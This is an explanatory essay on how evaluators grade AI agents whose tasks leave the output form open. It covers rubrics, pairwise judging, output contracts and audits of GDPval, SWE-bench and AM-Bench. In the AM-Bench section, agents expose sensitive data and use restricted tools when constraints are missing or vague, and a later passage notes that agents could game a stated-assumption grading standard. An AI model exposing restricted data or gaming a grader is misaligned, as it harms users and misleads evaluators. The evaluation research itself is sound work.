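# Grading agents' work when the task did not say what form the output should take

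## What makes an open-format task hard to grade

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a spreadsheet program. Developers, companies and safety institutes evaluate agents by grading their work on set tasks. Grading is easiest when the task specifies the form of the answer, such as a number, one of four options or a function with a given name. Much of what people ask for at work is open-format, meaning that the instructions do not fix the type, structure or length of the result. One agent may then answer with a paragraph and another with a spreadsheet, and the evaluator has to decide which did better.

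### Agents and what they hand over

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for office, software and research work, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and collects its output. It affects scores a good deal, so a score describes the model and harness together. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never complete the same task in a simpler harness.

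The deliverable is what the agent hands over as its result, which may be a message, one or more files, or a change to the state of a system. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps and tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The trajectory may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the evaluator needs to know whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of.

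People use "deliverable" in different senses. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the grader's instructions limit the word to files and forbid listing the agent's final chat message as a deliverable, although the grader judges the message and files together when the task calls for a file. A definition that includes the message suits open-format tasks better, because the agent may have put its whole answer there.

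Xu and colleagues sort benchmarks by what final acceptance depends on: an answer, a file, the state of an application, or a workflow with several stages. A benchmark's designers normally choose this before any agent runs, but in an open-format task the agent chooses it, and two agents may choose differently.

### An invented example

Suppose the owner of an online kitchen goods shop gives three agents the shop's sales records, stock records and website statistics, and tells them only to "look into why our March sales fell." Sales fell 18% from February to March because the best-selling coffee grinder was out of stock from 9 to 24 March.

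One agent replies with a two-sentence chat message and no attachment. It gives the stock-out as the cause, with the dates. Another returns a workbook whose four sheets break sales down by product, week and region. Every figure is right, and the grinder's row drops to zero for two weeks, but the workbook contains no conclusion. The third returns a twelve-slide deck with charts, a summary and a recommendation to advertise more. Its monthly totals are correct, but the agent blames a fall in website visitors when visitor numbers hardly moved.

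The owner could act on the message at once, could reach the answer from the workbook with some effort, and would waste money by following the deck. Substance is the correctness, completeness and reasoning of what a deliverable says or does. Presentation is how it is laid out and worded, including file type, length and visual polish. The message is best on the parts of substance that matter most, though the workbook holds evidence that the message lacks. The deck is well ahead on presentation.

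The request is also an underspecified task, meaning that it omits or is vague about something needed to determine what the requester wanted. This is separate from being open-format. For example, "Is the March total in this ledger correct?" leaves the form of the reply open, but it is clear what would count as a right answer.

### Four grading methods

Exact match compares the output with a stored reference answer. If the reference is "coffee grinder out of stock", the message fails because it reads "the grinder sold out on the 9th and only came back on the 24th", and the workbook and the deck fail as well. The evaluator can instead search for the words "grinder" and "stock", but then the workbook passes because it has a row for the grinder and a column for stock, and the deck passes if one slide lists stock levels by product.

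Grading can go wrong even when the answers are numbers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. Because these changes were made together, it is unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the rounding problem.

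Tests are programs that run or inspect the output and return pass or fail. For the March request, a test might open a file called `march.xlsx` and check the totals. The message fails because there is no file, and the deck fails because it is the wrong kind of file. The workbook passes if its agent happened to choose that name, even though it doesn't answer the owner's question.

Software benchmarks show how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code, and hidden tests decide whether its code change passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That rate does not apply to the whole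 set, because the audit covered only problems the model had trouble with, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the set. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails on import. In another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which the description mentions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are also broken.

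An output contract, which specifies the files, names and structure that the agent must return, would have prevented the import failure, but it would not have stopped tests from passing wrong work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran strengthened tests on 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Project maintainers also want more than passing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that they would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Those agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so METR cautions against taking the scores at face value but does not present the result as a fixed limit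 on what the agents can do.

Some benchmark designers deal with this by grading with code wherever they can. The deliverables in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) range from machine-tool paths and 3D meshes to free-text reports. Its designers reject any task whose only proposed scoring method is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, and rework it until a program can check the output. For the March request, that could mean telling the agent to write the cause on one line of a text file. This would make grading much easier, but the task would no longer be open-format or measure whether an agent can choose a sensible form for its answer.

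The other two methods need a judge, which can be a person or a model grader (a language model that scores or compares outputs).

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often each marked pass or fail, against which the judge scores an output. Rubrics cope with varied wording and can give partial credit. They also force the evaluator to put a price on things that the request never ranked. Here is an invented ten-point rubric for the March request, none of whose criteria looks unreasonable:

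| Criterion | Message | Workbook | Deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the stock-out as the cause (4 points) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives correct totals for February and March (3 points) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends a next step (1 point) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Formatting and style (2 points) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The deck scores higher than the message even though it gives the wrong cause, and one of its points is for a recommendation based on that mistake. If the evaluator makes the cause worth seven points instead of four, the message scores higher. That rubric is probably better, but it depends on a guess about what the owner cares about.

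In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for one task and picks the better or declares a tie. Nobody has to write down weights, and the two outputs need not be of the same kind, but the judge still has to decide which qualities matter most. A judge who knows about the grinder will prefer the message to the deck. A judge who doesn't know about it and lacks the time to check the stock records may prefer the deck, because it has twelve slides of apparent analysis and the message has only two lines of assertion. If different judges handle different pairs, their verdicts may not produce a consistent ranking. One who knows about the grinder picks the message over the deck, another picks the workbook over the message because it contains evidence, and a third, who does not know the cause, picks the deck over the workbook because it at least states an answer. Each output then loses to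 one of the others, so none is best. A win also shows only which output was judged better. Either the workbook or the deck can win a comparison between them, although neither gives the owner a correct answer.

### Three different problems

If an evaluator finds that the deck was graded higher than the message, at least three things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

Nobody may have decided what counts as finishing the task. The owner might have wanted a quick answer, or something to show to investors on Friday, in which case a bare message is a poor result even though it is true. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and the March request does not meet that standard. A more careful judge will not help, because there is no agreed standard to apply. Someone has to make the request more precise,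 or the evaluator has to decide which readings of it are acceptable.

A second possibility is that the grader never saw all of each output. A harness that collects only files will submit nothing for the agent that answered in chat. Files need rendering, which means turning them into text or images that the grader can see, and this can lose content. The grader will miss the charts if it receives only the text of the slides, and three of the workbook's four sheets if it receives only the first. Even a fair judge would then give a wrong verdict, and the only way to find out why would be to look at what the grader received, because the score wouldn't show it.

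Finally, the grader may have had a clear standard and a full view of both outputs and still let presentation sway the verdict. Format sensitivity is how much a grader's verdict changes when presentation changes and substance does not. If the deck's argument would have lost to the true answer when pasted into a plain message, then the deck won because of its slides. Preferring good presentation is an error when the grader lets layout substitute for a correct answer, but not when the presentation itself is useful. A chart that lets the owner see the two empty weeks at a glance deserves some credit, and a workbook that nobody can read fails at part of its purpose.

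### GDPval

Much of the evidence on how people and models grade dissimilar deliverables comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a human expert. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, which it calls the gold subset. Each of these takes an expert almost seven hours on average.

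In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the expected deliverables are mostly files: documents, spreadsheets, slide decks, diagrams, audio and video. The main grading method is pairwise comparison. An expert from the same occupation sees the request and the reference files, then ranks unlabelled deliverables from the AI and a person. The AI deliverable can be judged better than, as good as or worse than the human one. The blinding is imperfect because the organisers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style of the outputs.

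Experts who graded the same output often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measure agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged over many outputs. Agreement between experts was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders chose win or loss at random, so even experts with over an hour for each comparison were some way from a common standard. OpenAI's experimental model grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

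GDPval also has rubrics, which its task writers created to make grading more consistent. EvalScope's *GDPval*, the documentation of a software package for running the benchmark, reproduces part of one. The task asks an auditor for a new spreadsheet titled "Sample". The rubric gives two points for an Excel workbook of that name and five for overall formatting and style. The points for the filename are fair because the request stated the name. Applying the same criterion to the March request would penalise agents for failing to guess. According to EvalScope, OpenAI no longer accepts outputs for grading through its own service, so outside users must arrange human comparisons or build a model grader themselves. Scores from those model graders are not official GDPval results.

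GDPval provides limited evidence about open-format tasks because most of its tasks are well specified. The expert graders rated about 89% of the tasks as well specified, about 8% as underspecified and the remaining 2 to 3% as overspecified, with nearly the same split in the public subset and the full set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, also describes the tasks as well specified. Instructions counted as well specified if they were as clear and detailed as the experts would expect at work, even if they didn't name a file type. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues gave the agent a general instruction to use standard types such as PDF or XLSX when a request did not ask for a particular one. Still, most GDPval tasks are much closer to the auditor's spreadsheet than to the March request. OpenAI acknowledges this gap with the example of a lawyer who has to talk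 to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut context and formatting instructions from the prompts, the model they tested did worse.

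## Whether to name the deliverable in the prompt

Before running any agent, the evaluator has to decide how much to tell it about the form of the result. The evaluator can set an output contract, give a default such as "use standard file types" that applies only where the request doesn't specify the form, or pass the request on unchanged and let the agent choose.

For the March request, a contract might add: "State the main cause in one sentence in `cause.txt`, and put the monthly totals in `totals.xlsx`, one row per month." All three agents would then return the same two files, so a grader could compare the stated causes side by side and a program could check the totals. But the agents would also learn from the contract that the owner most wants to know the main cause, which the agent that returned a workbook without a conclusion had failed to work out.

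Leaving the form open tests whether the agent can work out what form the output should take, and it is the most realistic choice if the system's users write requests like the owner's. But it makes scores harder to interpret, because a low score could come from bad analysis, a badly chosen form, or a grader who didn't know how to grade an unusual output.

A default removes some odd outputs, such as files that the grader cannot open, but the agent still chooses between a document and a deck. Its effect on scores is unclear. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to use standard file types, put requested deliverables in files, keep the accompanying message to four sentences and check every page as an image before submitting. The model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points with this prompt, but some or all of the gain may have come from the other instructions.

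Some defaults restrict the form more than they appear to. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, the benchmarking firm's version of GDPval. The firm adds no filenames of its own, but agents must submit at least one file, so an agent would have to put the two-sentence reply to the March request in a document.

The required form may also affect which system ranks first. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate for every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the file type may not be the reason. Still, if an evaluator requires a slide deck from every system, the grades will partly measure skill at making slide decks.

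### How an output contract works

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, give a formal version. Their benchmark adapts 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks and runs every model in the same harness. Each task has a contract, which is a list of pairs (aⱼ, φⱼ). The first item, aⱼ, is the path where a file must be. The second, φⱼ, is a validity check that takes the file's contents and returns 1 if they are acceptable and 0 if they are not. When the agent stops, the evaluator computes:

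Sat = ∏ⱼ 1[a file exists at aⱼ] × φⱼ(contents of the file at aⱼ)

The term in square brackets is 1 if the file exists and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula multiplies the terms, Sat is 1 only if every file exists and passes its check.

Suppose the checks are that `cause.txt` holds one sentence and that `totals.xlsx` opens as a workbook with columns for month and total. An agent that writes a good `cause.txt` but saves the workbook as `march_totals.xlsx` gets 1 for the first file and 0 for the second, so its Sat is 0. An agent that wrongly blames website traffic but produces both files as specified gets a Sat of 1. An agent can therefore satisfy the contract with a wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues score correctness separately, using code for 125 tasks, a model grader for 73 and a mixture of the two for 35.

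They also dropped every candidate task for which they could not define a contract or a reliable scorer. That makes sense for a benchmark that compares 42 models, but it probably removes many of the tasks whose results have no predictable form. If so, a high score is weak evidence about how an agent would handle the March request.

Contracts can cause many failures. Liu and colleagues classified 333 failed runs on a sample of 30 tasks. In 90 of them (27%), the agent either ran out of time or did not write the required file. The share was 38.5% for models run on a single local graphics card and 16.3% for commercial models. Because the category combines two problems, it does not show how many agents had the right answer but put it in the wrong place. The strongest models seem to have little trouble with either problem. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had four failures between them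 in the sample, none of them in this category.

In one task, the agent was shown an image of a book and had to write the name of the disease that killed its author to `answer.txt`. One model gave the correct answer inside text that looked like a file-writing command, but it never ran a command, so the file did not exist. A model grader gave it full marks, which Liu and colleagues count as a grading error. They are right if the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can get work done on a computer, but a zero would be misleading if the aim were to measure whether the model can recognise a book and recall a fact.

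### Exact filenames

Two of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks even specify filenames. AA-Briefcase has tasks from simulated business projects lasting several weeks, and Harvey LAB-AA has 120 legal tasks, such as writing memos and marking up contracts. In both, the prompt ends with a list of files to submit "by exact name" in a particular folder.

Harvey LAB-AA is based on a benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company. Harvey tries to match files whose names are slightly off, while Artificial Analysis counts them as not produced and acknowledges that this can lower its scores relative to Harvey's. Each rubric has between 44 and 90 criteria, and the headline score gives credit only when a judge passes all of them. If a task calls for one memo and the agent misspells its filename, every criterion fails before any judge reads the memo, and the agent gets zero, just as it would if it had written nothing.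 If a criterion depends on several files and at least one is present, judges grade what is there and treat the rest as absent.

Requiring an exact name measures instruction following if the prompt states the name clearly and the name matters to whoever receives the work. A script that loads `totals.xlsx` will break if the file is called something else. A lawyer who asked for `memo.docx` and got `memo_final.docx` would open it and barely notice the difference, so a zero there discards good work. A zero is even worse if the name appears only in the tests, as with the `get_annotation` function in SWE-bench Verified. With lenient matching, the grading software may pick up a draft if the agent left two similar files in the folder.

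The evaluator can avoid much of this by reporting compliance and quality separately. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) do this for short answers in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*. Their first score is the share of answers that are both right and in the required format. The second is the accuracy the model would get if a perfect reader could find its answer in any format. Since no such reader is available, they estimate the second score by dividing the first by the share of answers that followed the format. If 60 of 100 answers follow the format and 45 of those are right, the first score is 45% and the estimate is 45 / 0.60 = 75%. This assumes that the other 40 answers are right about as often, so the estimate may be too high if the model tends to miss the format on harder problems. For files, a more direct check is to rename the near misses by hand, grade them, and publish both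 scores.

### GDPval with shorter prompts

GPT-5 performed worse on GDPval's shortened prompts, which is relevant to open-format tasks but does not isolate the effect of format. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing detailed formatting expectations along with directions on where to find data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. They say the model struggled in particular to work out the context, which suggests that the formatting instructions were not the main loss. The human experts presumably worked from the full instructions, so GPT-5 may also have lost some comparisons for not meeting expectations that were missing from its prompt. To find the effect of format, an evaluator would have to remove only the formatting instructions. The experiment also used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates are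 not comparable with GDPval's main results.

### Does imposing a format make the work worse?

Researchers have better-controlled evidence from shorter tasks, where they ask the same questions with and without a required format. The effects used to be large even for trivial formats. Do and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark its final answer in seven ways, such as bold type or double brackets, on a multiple-choice exam. The variance in accuracy across the seven was 235, a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Examples, repeated instructions and some extra training reduced the variance to 0.71, a standard deviation of less than one point.

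Results for newer models are more mixed. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models maths, science and logic problems and asked for answers either in free form or in JSON (text arranged in named fields that a program can read), XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost 0.9 to 6.6 points of accuracy on average. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. In a test of five models' writing, asking for LaTeX lowered the scores from a model grader by 5 to 16 points. Most of that loss remained when Lee and colleagues stripped out the markup before grading, so the prose itself had got worse.

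Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much bigger loss in one of the models whose scores had not dropped in those tests. On hard competition maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. It scored 80.7% when asked for the same steps in ordinary prose, so the longer instructions explain about 8 points of the drop and the format about 28. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the length limit, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Fan concludes that a format hurts when the problem already takes a model close to the limit of what it can do. Claude Opus 4.7 fits this pattern, falling from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder set of problems, though the difference is only seven problems out of 133.

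My best explanation for the two Haiku results would be the kind of format each test required.

Fan's prompt was 1,774 characters long and required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, whereas Lee and colleagues asked for little more than the reasoning and the answer. Fan's other results also suggest that the long list of fields hurt more than the JSON format itself. GPT-4o mini lost 26 points with the long list, but only 9 when any valid JSON was acceptable, and the smaller drop could be chance.

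Asking for a format is also different from enforcing it through constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next word or symbol that would break the format. Lee and colleagues found that for open-weight models, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and required format stay the same. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and gives the right answer a probability of 60%, well-formed wrong answers 20% and malformed text 20%. Blocking the malformed text raises the right answer's probability to 60 / 80 = 75%. In general, a probability P becomes P / Z, where Z depends on how much probability the format allows at each step and is never more than 1.

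Nguyen and colleagues tested open models and got results consistent with this, but they counted a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so part of the gain is better compliance with the format. The proof also requires that the format allow the right answer. If the contract for the March request had a `cause` field that accepted only "traffic", "price" or "season", every agent would have to give a wrong answer.

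Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from making a model reason and format at the same time. When Lee and colleagues let open-weight models answer freely and then convert the answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Fan used the same method to recover 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy in Haiku and GPT-4o mini. An agent that explores the sales records for fifty steps and then saves a file already works in roughly this order. A contract that only names two files would therefore probably reduce a strong agent's accuracy very little, while a report with twenty compulsory fields might reduce it more. This extrapolates from exam-style problems, but an evaluator can check it by running both versions.

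### Choosing, and running both versions

A reasonable rule is to specify exactly what the person or program using the result would specify. If a script will read the output, the prompt should give exact names and columns. If the evaluator wants to know whether agents can find the cause of a fall in sales, a short description of the output format makes the answers comparable, as long as it allows any answer and lets the agent reason first. If the evaluator wants to know what the shop's owner would actually get, the prompt should leave the form open. A default form is useful mainly when the harness or grader can handle only certain kinds of output, and the prompt should then tell the agent about that limit.

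When both capability and judgement about form matter, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without the contract, keeping the agents, harness and criteria for substance the same. Suppose one agent scores 80% with the contract and 50% without it, and another scores 70% and 65%. The first is better at the analysis when it knows what to hand over, but the second is the safer choice for an owner who writes vague requests. With only one version, the evaluator could rank the agents but couldn't tell whether the ranking reflected their analysis or their judgement about form.

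The gap in scores between the two versions may partly reflect graders' trouble with unfamiliar outputs as well as agents' skill in choosing a form, so someone should read the deliverables that scored much lower without the contract. The contract should also avoid giving away the substance, so "put your answer in `answer.docx`" is better than "state the main cause in `cause.txt`". Agents' results vary from run to run, so each version needs several attempts per task. If that costs too much, a random subset of the tasks is enough to show whether the agents' ranking depends on the contract.

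## What counts as an acceptable answer when the request left it open

An evaluator who leaves the form open still needs a rule for deciding which outputs pass. There are at least four possible rules, and they lead to different results on the March request.

### Four standards

The request "Look into why our March sales fell" doesn't specify which month to compare March with. The owner was thinking of February. Suppose a fourth agent compares March with March of last year. It finds a much bigger fall, correctly attributes most of it to a spring promotion that the shop did not repeat, and states at the start of its memo which months it compared.

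A hidden reference is an answer that the evaluator writes in advance and the agent cannot see. If the reference is "the coffee grinder was out of stock" and the grader accepts any wording, the message passes and the other three outputs fail. This kind of grading takes little effort and is repeatable. But the memo fails even though the request did not rule out its interpretation, so the score partly measures whether the agent happened to interpret the request as the evaluator did.

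Under a consistency standard, any true output that fits a sensible reading of the request passes. This is fairer to agents, but the evaluator has to decide which readings are sensible, and the task's owner may still receive something useless.

Under the client acceptance standard, work is acceptable if a reasonable client would accept it. The owner would probably accept the message, perhaps after asking for the figures, and send back the workbook. The owner might also accept the deck if nobody checked the visitor numbers, so the standard only works if we imagine a client who has checked the substance.

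The last standard lets the agent choose any reasonable interpretation of the request as long as it states its assumption. The owner can then spot a misunderstanding quickly. An agent could abuse this by assuming whatever makes the task easiest, so the grader has to check that the assumption was reasonable as well as stated.

| Standard | Message | Workbook | Deck | Year-on-year memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
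| Hidden reference | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Consistent with the request | Pass | Debatable | Fail | Pass |
| Reasonable client would accept | Probably | No | Only if unchecked | Depends on the client |
| Reasonable assumption, stated | Narrow fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The message fails the last test only because it leaves out the words "compared with February".

An evaluator can combine these standards by listing the acceptable readings of the request before any agent runs, accepting any output that follows one of them and makes clear which one, and then asking whether a client who meant that reading would use the result. This takes more work than grading against a hidden reference, which is probably why most benchmarks don't do it.

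### AM-Bench and the cost of guessing

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how well agents score against a hidden reference as the request gets vaguer. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is fully specified. Each of the other six makes one kind of information ambiguous or leaves it out: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). Five models ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

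Completion means the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the restrictions in the full version, including any missing from the version it received. Success requires both. The last column of the table is an estimate of what success would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Success with questions answered |
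|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Completion fell from 77.0% to 13.8%, but the request changed while the reference answer stayed the same. In one task, the full request is for the number of lines in a file, given as a single integer, and the ambiguous version is for "a suitable summary" of the file. An agent that writes a good paragraph about the contents has done what was requested but still fails, because the checker accepts only the line count. The version with no goal gives the file's location and some restrictions but no task, so asking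 what to do is about the only sensible response.

These figures are therefore a reasonable estimate of how often an unaided agent would deliver what one requester had in mind. They are much weaker evidence that agents do bad work on vague requests, since the checker would reject good work based on any other reading of the request. The required steps add to the problem, as when one agent given an ambiguous version of the directory task failed on completion because it never ran a prescribed validation tool.

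When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full information, but every finished run broke a hidden restriction. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full version bans protected profiles and describes two tools as private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and invites the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that does so is marked as non-compliant for following its instructions, so a success rate of zero shows little about how careful it is.

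The ambiguous version is a better test because it gives a careful agent a reason to stop and ask. It still bans clearly secret material but describes the same two tools as useful for the submission. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, on 33 tasks where restricted tools were available in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in 98 of 99 runs with the constraints missing, 56 of 99 ambiguous runs and none of the 99 fully specified runs, which shows that it could obey the restriction when someone spelled it out.

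Vaguer requests also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success on fully specified tasks but came fourth and fifth of the five models on the average of the six vaguer versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came last on the fully specified tasks, came first when the goal was missing. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the vaguer versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

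Some of these differences depend on how the evaluator treats questions. Nobody answered the agents when they asked for clarification, so an agent that asked and waited failed on completion. To estimate the effect, Huang and colleagues adjusted each run's result:

J′ = (1 − C) × J + C × F

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not. C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification at any point and 0 if not. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the same task. A run in which the agent asked for clarification scores F, and any other run scores J. For example, if a model and harness succeeded in two of their three fully specified runs, any run in which the agent asked for clarification scores 0.67.

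This adjustment raises success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of the runs with no goal. Agents probably notice a missing goal more easily than a vague one, which would explain the reversal. The adjustment also moves NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead, averaged over the vaguer versions, because agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and about 10% in the other harnesses. The average order of the models stays the same, so unanswered questions don't explain why the two GPT models fell behind.

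The estimate favors agents that ask. It assumes the user supplies everything in the full version and the agent then performs as if it had known this from the start. A bare "please specify" gets as much credit as a precise question, and the adjustment cancels any violation that came before the question. It also gives no credit to an agent that made a sensible guess and said so.

### When removing information creates a different task

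Removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users, which has a different right answer. An agent that returns all users has not misunderstood the request. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to filter out such cases in *LHAW*.

Pu and colleagues start with a well-specified prompt. A language model splits it into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1: criticality, for whether the task would fail without it, and guessability, for whether an agent could infer it. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). An essential filename that an agent has some chance of guessing scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and one that it could not guess scores 1. The software then deletes one or two pieces. It can also replace them with vague wording such as "the file". They found that vague wording could be harder for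 agents than deletion, because it often led to a confident wrong assumption when a missing detail might have prompted a question.

Pu and colleagues then run agents on each shortened prompt several times. They call a prompt "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed but the end states differ, and "benign" if every run reaches the same successful result. When every run fails in the same way, a model grader checks whether the agents completed a valid new task. If so, they drop the prompt. Of 233 candidates based on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, 18 (8%) turned out to be new tasks.

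The filter improves on leaving the reference fixed, but it probably misses cases that matter for open-format tasks. Pu and colleagues define an end state by which of the original task's checkpoints, or graded sub-goals, the agent passed. Suppose one agent answers a vague request with a memo that passes two checkpoints, and another answers with a spreadsheet that passes three. Their end states differ, so the prompt stays in the benchmark as outcome-critical, even if both outputs were reasonable.

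### Tests that are too strict and too lenient

Hidden tests for code are also a kind of hidden reference, and they can wrongly penalise the agent. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and classed 35.5% as having tests that enforce unstated implementation details and 18.8% as having tests for extra behaviour that the description leaves out. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

A standard that agents cannot infer from the request may reward them for what they remember. The tests for one problem in Django, a web framework, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling in its written reasoning that Django had introduced it around version 4.1. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

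METR's study of project maintainers found grading errors in the agent's favour. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, almost all of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human fixes. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before.

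Each model's acceptance rate is divided by that human figure, so a model whose changes maintainers would accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their maintainer scores. The gap was 35 points before the adjustment, so a good part of it reflects how picky or inconsistent reviewers are with anyone's code.

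Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke other code or did not fix the reported bug, which would matter even to a user who never reads the code. The review was artificial in some ways, as maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and agreed to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may well differ for the models of late 2026.

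METR also looked for good work that the tests had rejected and found it in only one of 27 issues. This figure and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests or the description had a flaw. METR checked whether particular rejected changes were good, and a change can be wrong even if the test that rejected it was unfair.

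OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro found some tests that reject correct fixes and others that cover so little that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers picked low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Making every test stricter or looser would fix one problem and worsen the other, so the evaluator needs to read a sample of both passes and failures.

### What a reasonable client would accept

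Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* grades agents' work by client acceptance on 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average. Three evaluators see the brief, the agent's deliverable and the professional's, and judge whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Each rates the work as failing, meeting or exceeding that standard, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work meets or exceeds the standard.

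Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) reported a top automation rate of 2.5% when they introduced the benchmark. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may come from a better harness, which added a second agent to criticise the work and gave each project up to 24 hours. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the November 2026 figures from Anthropic's comparison: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

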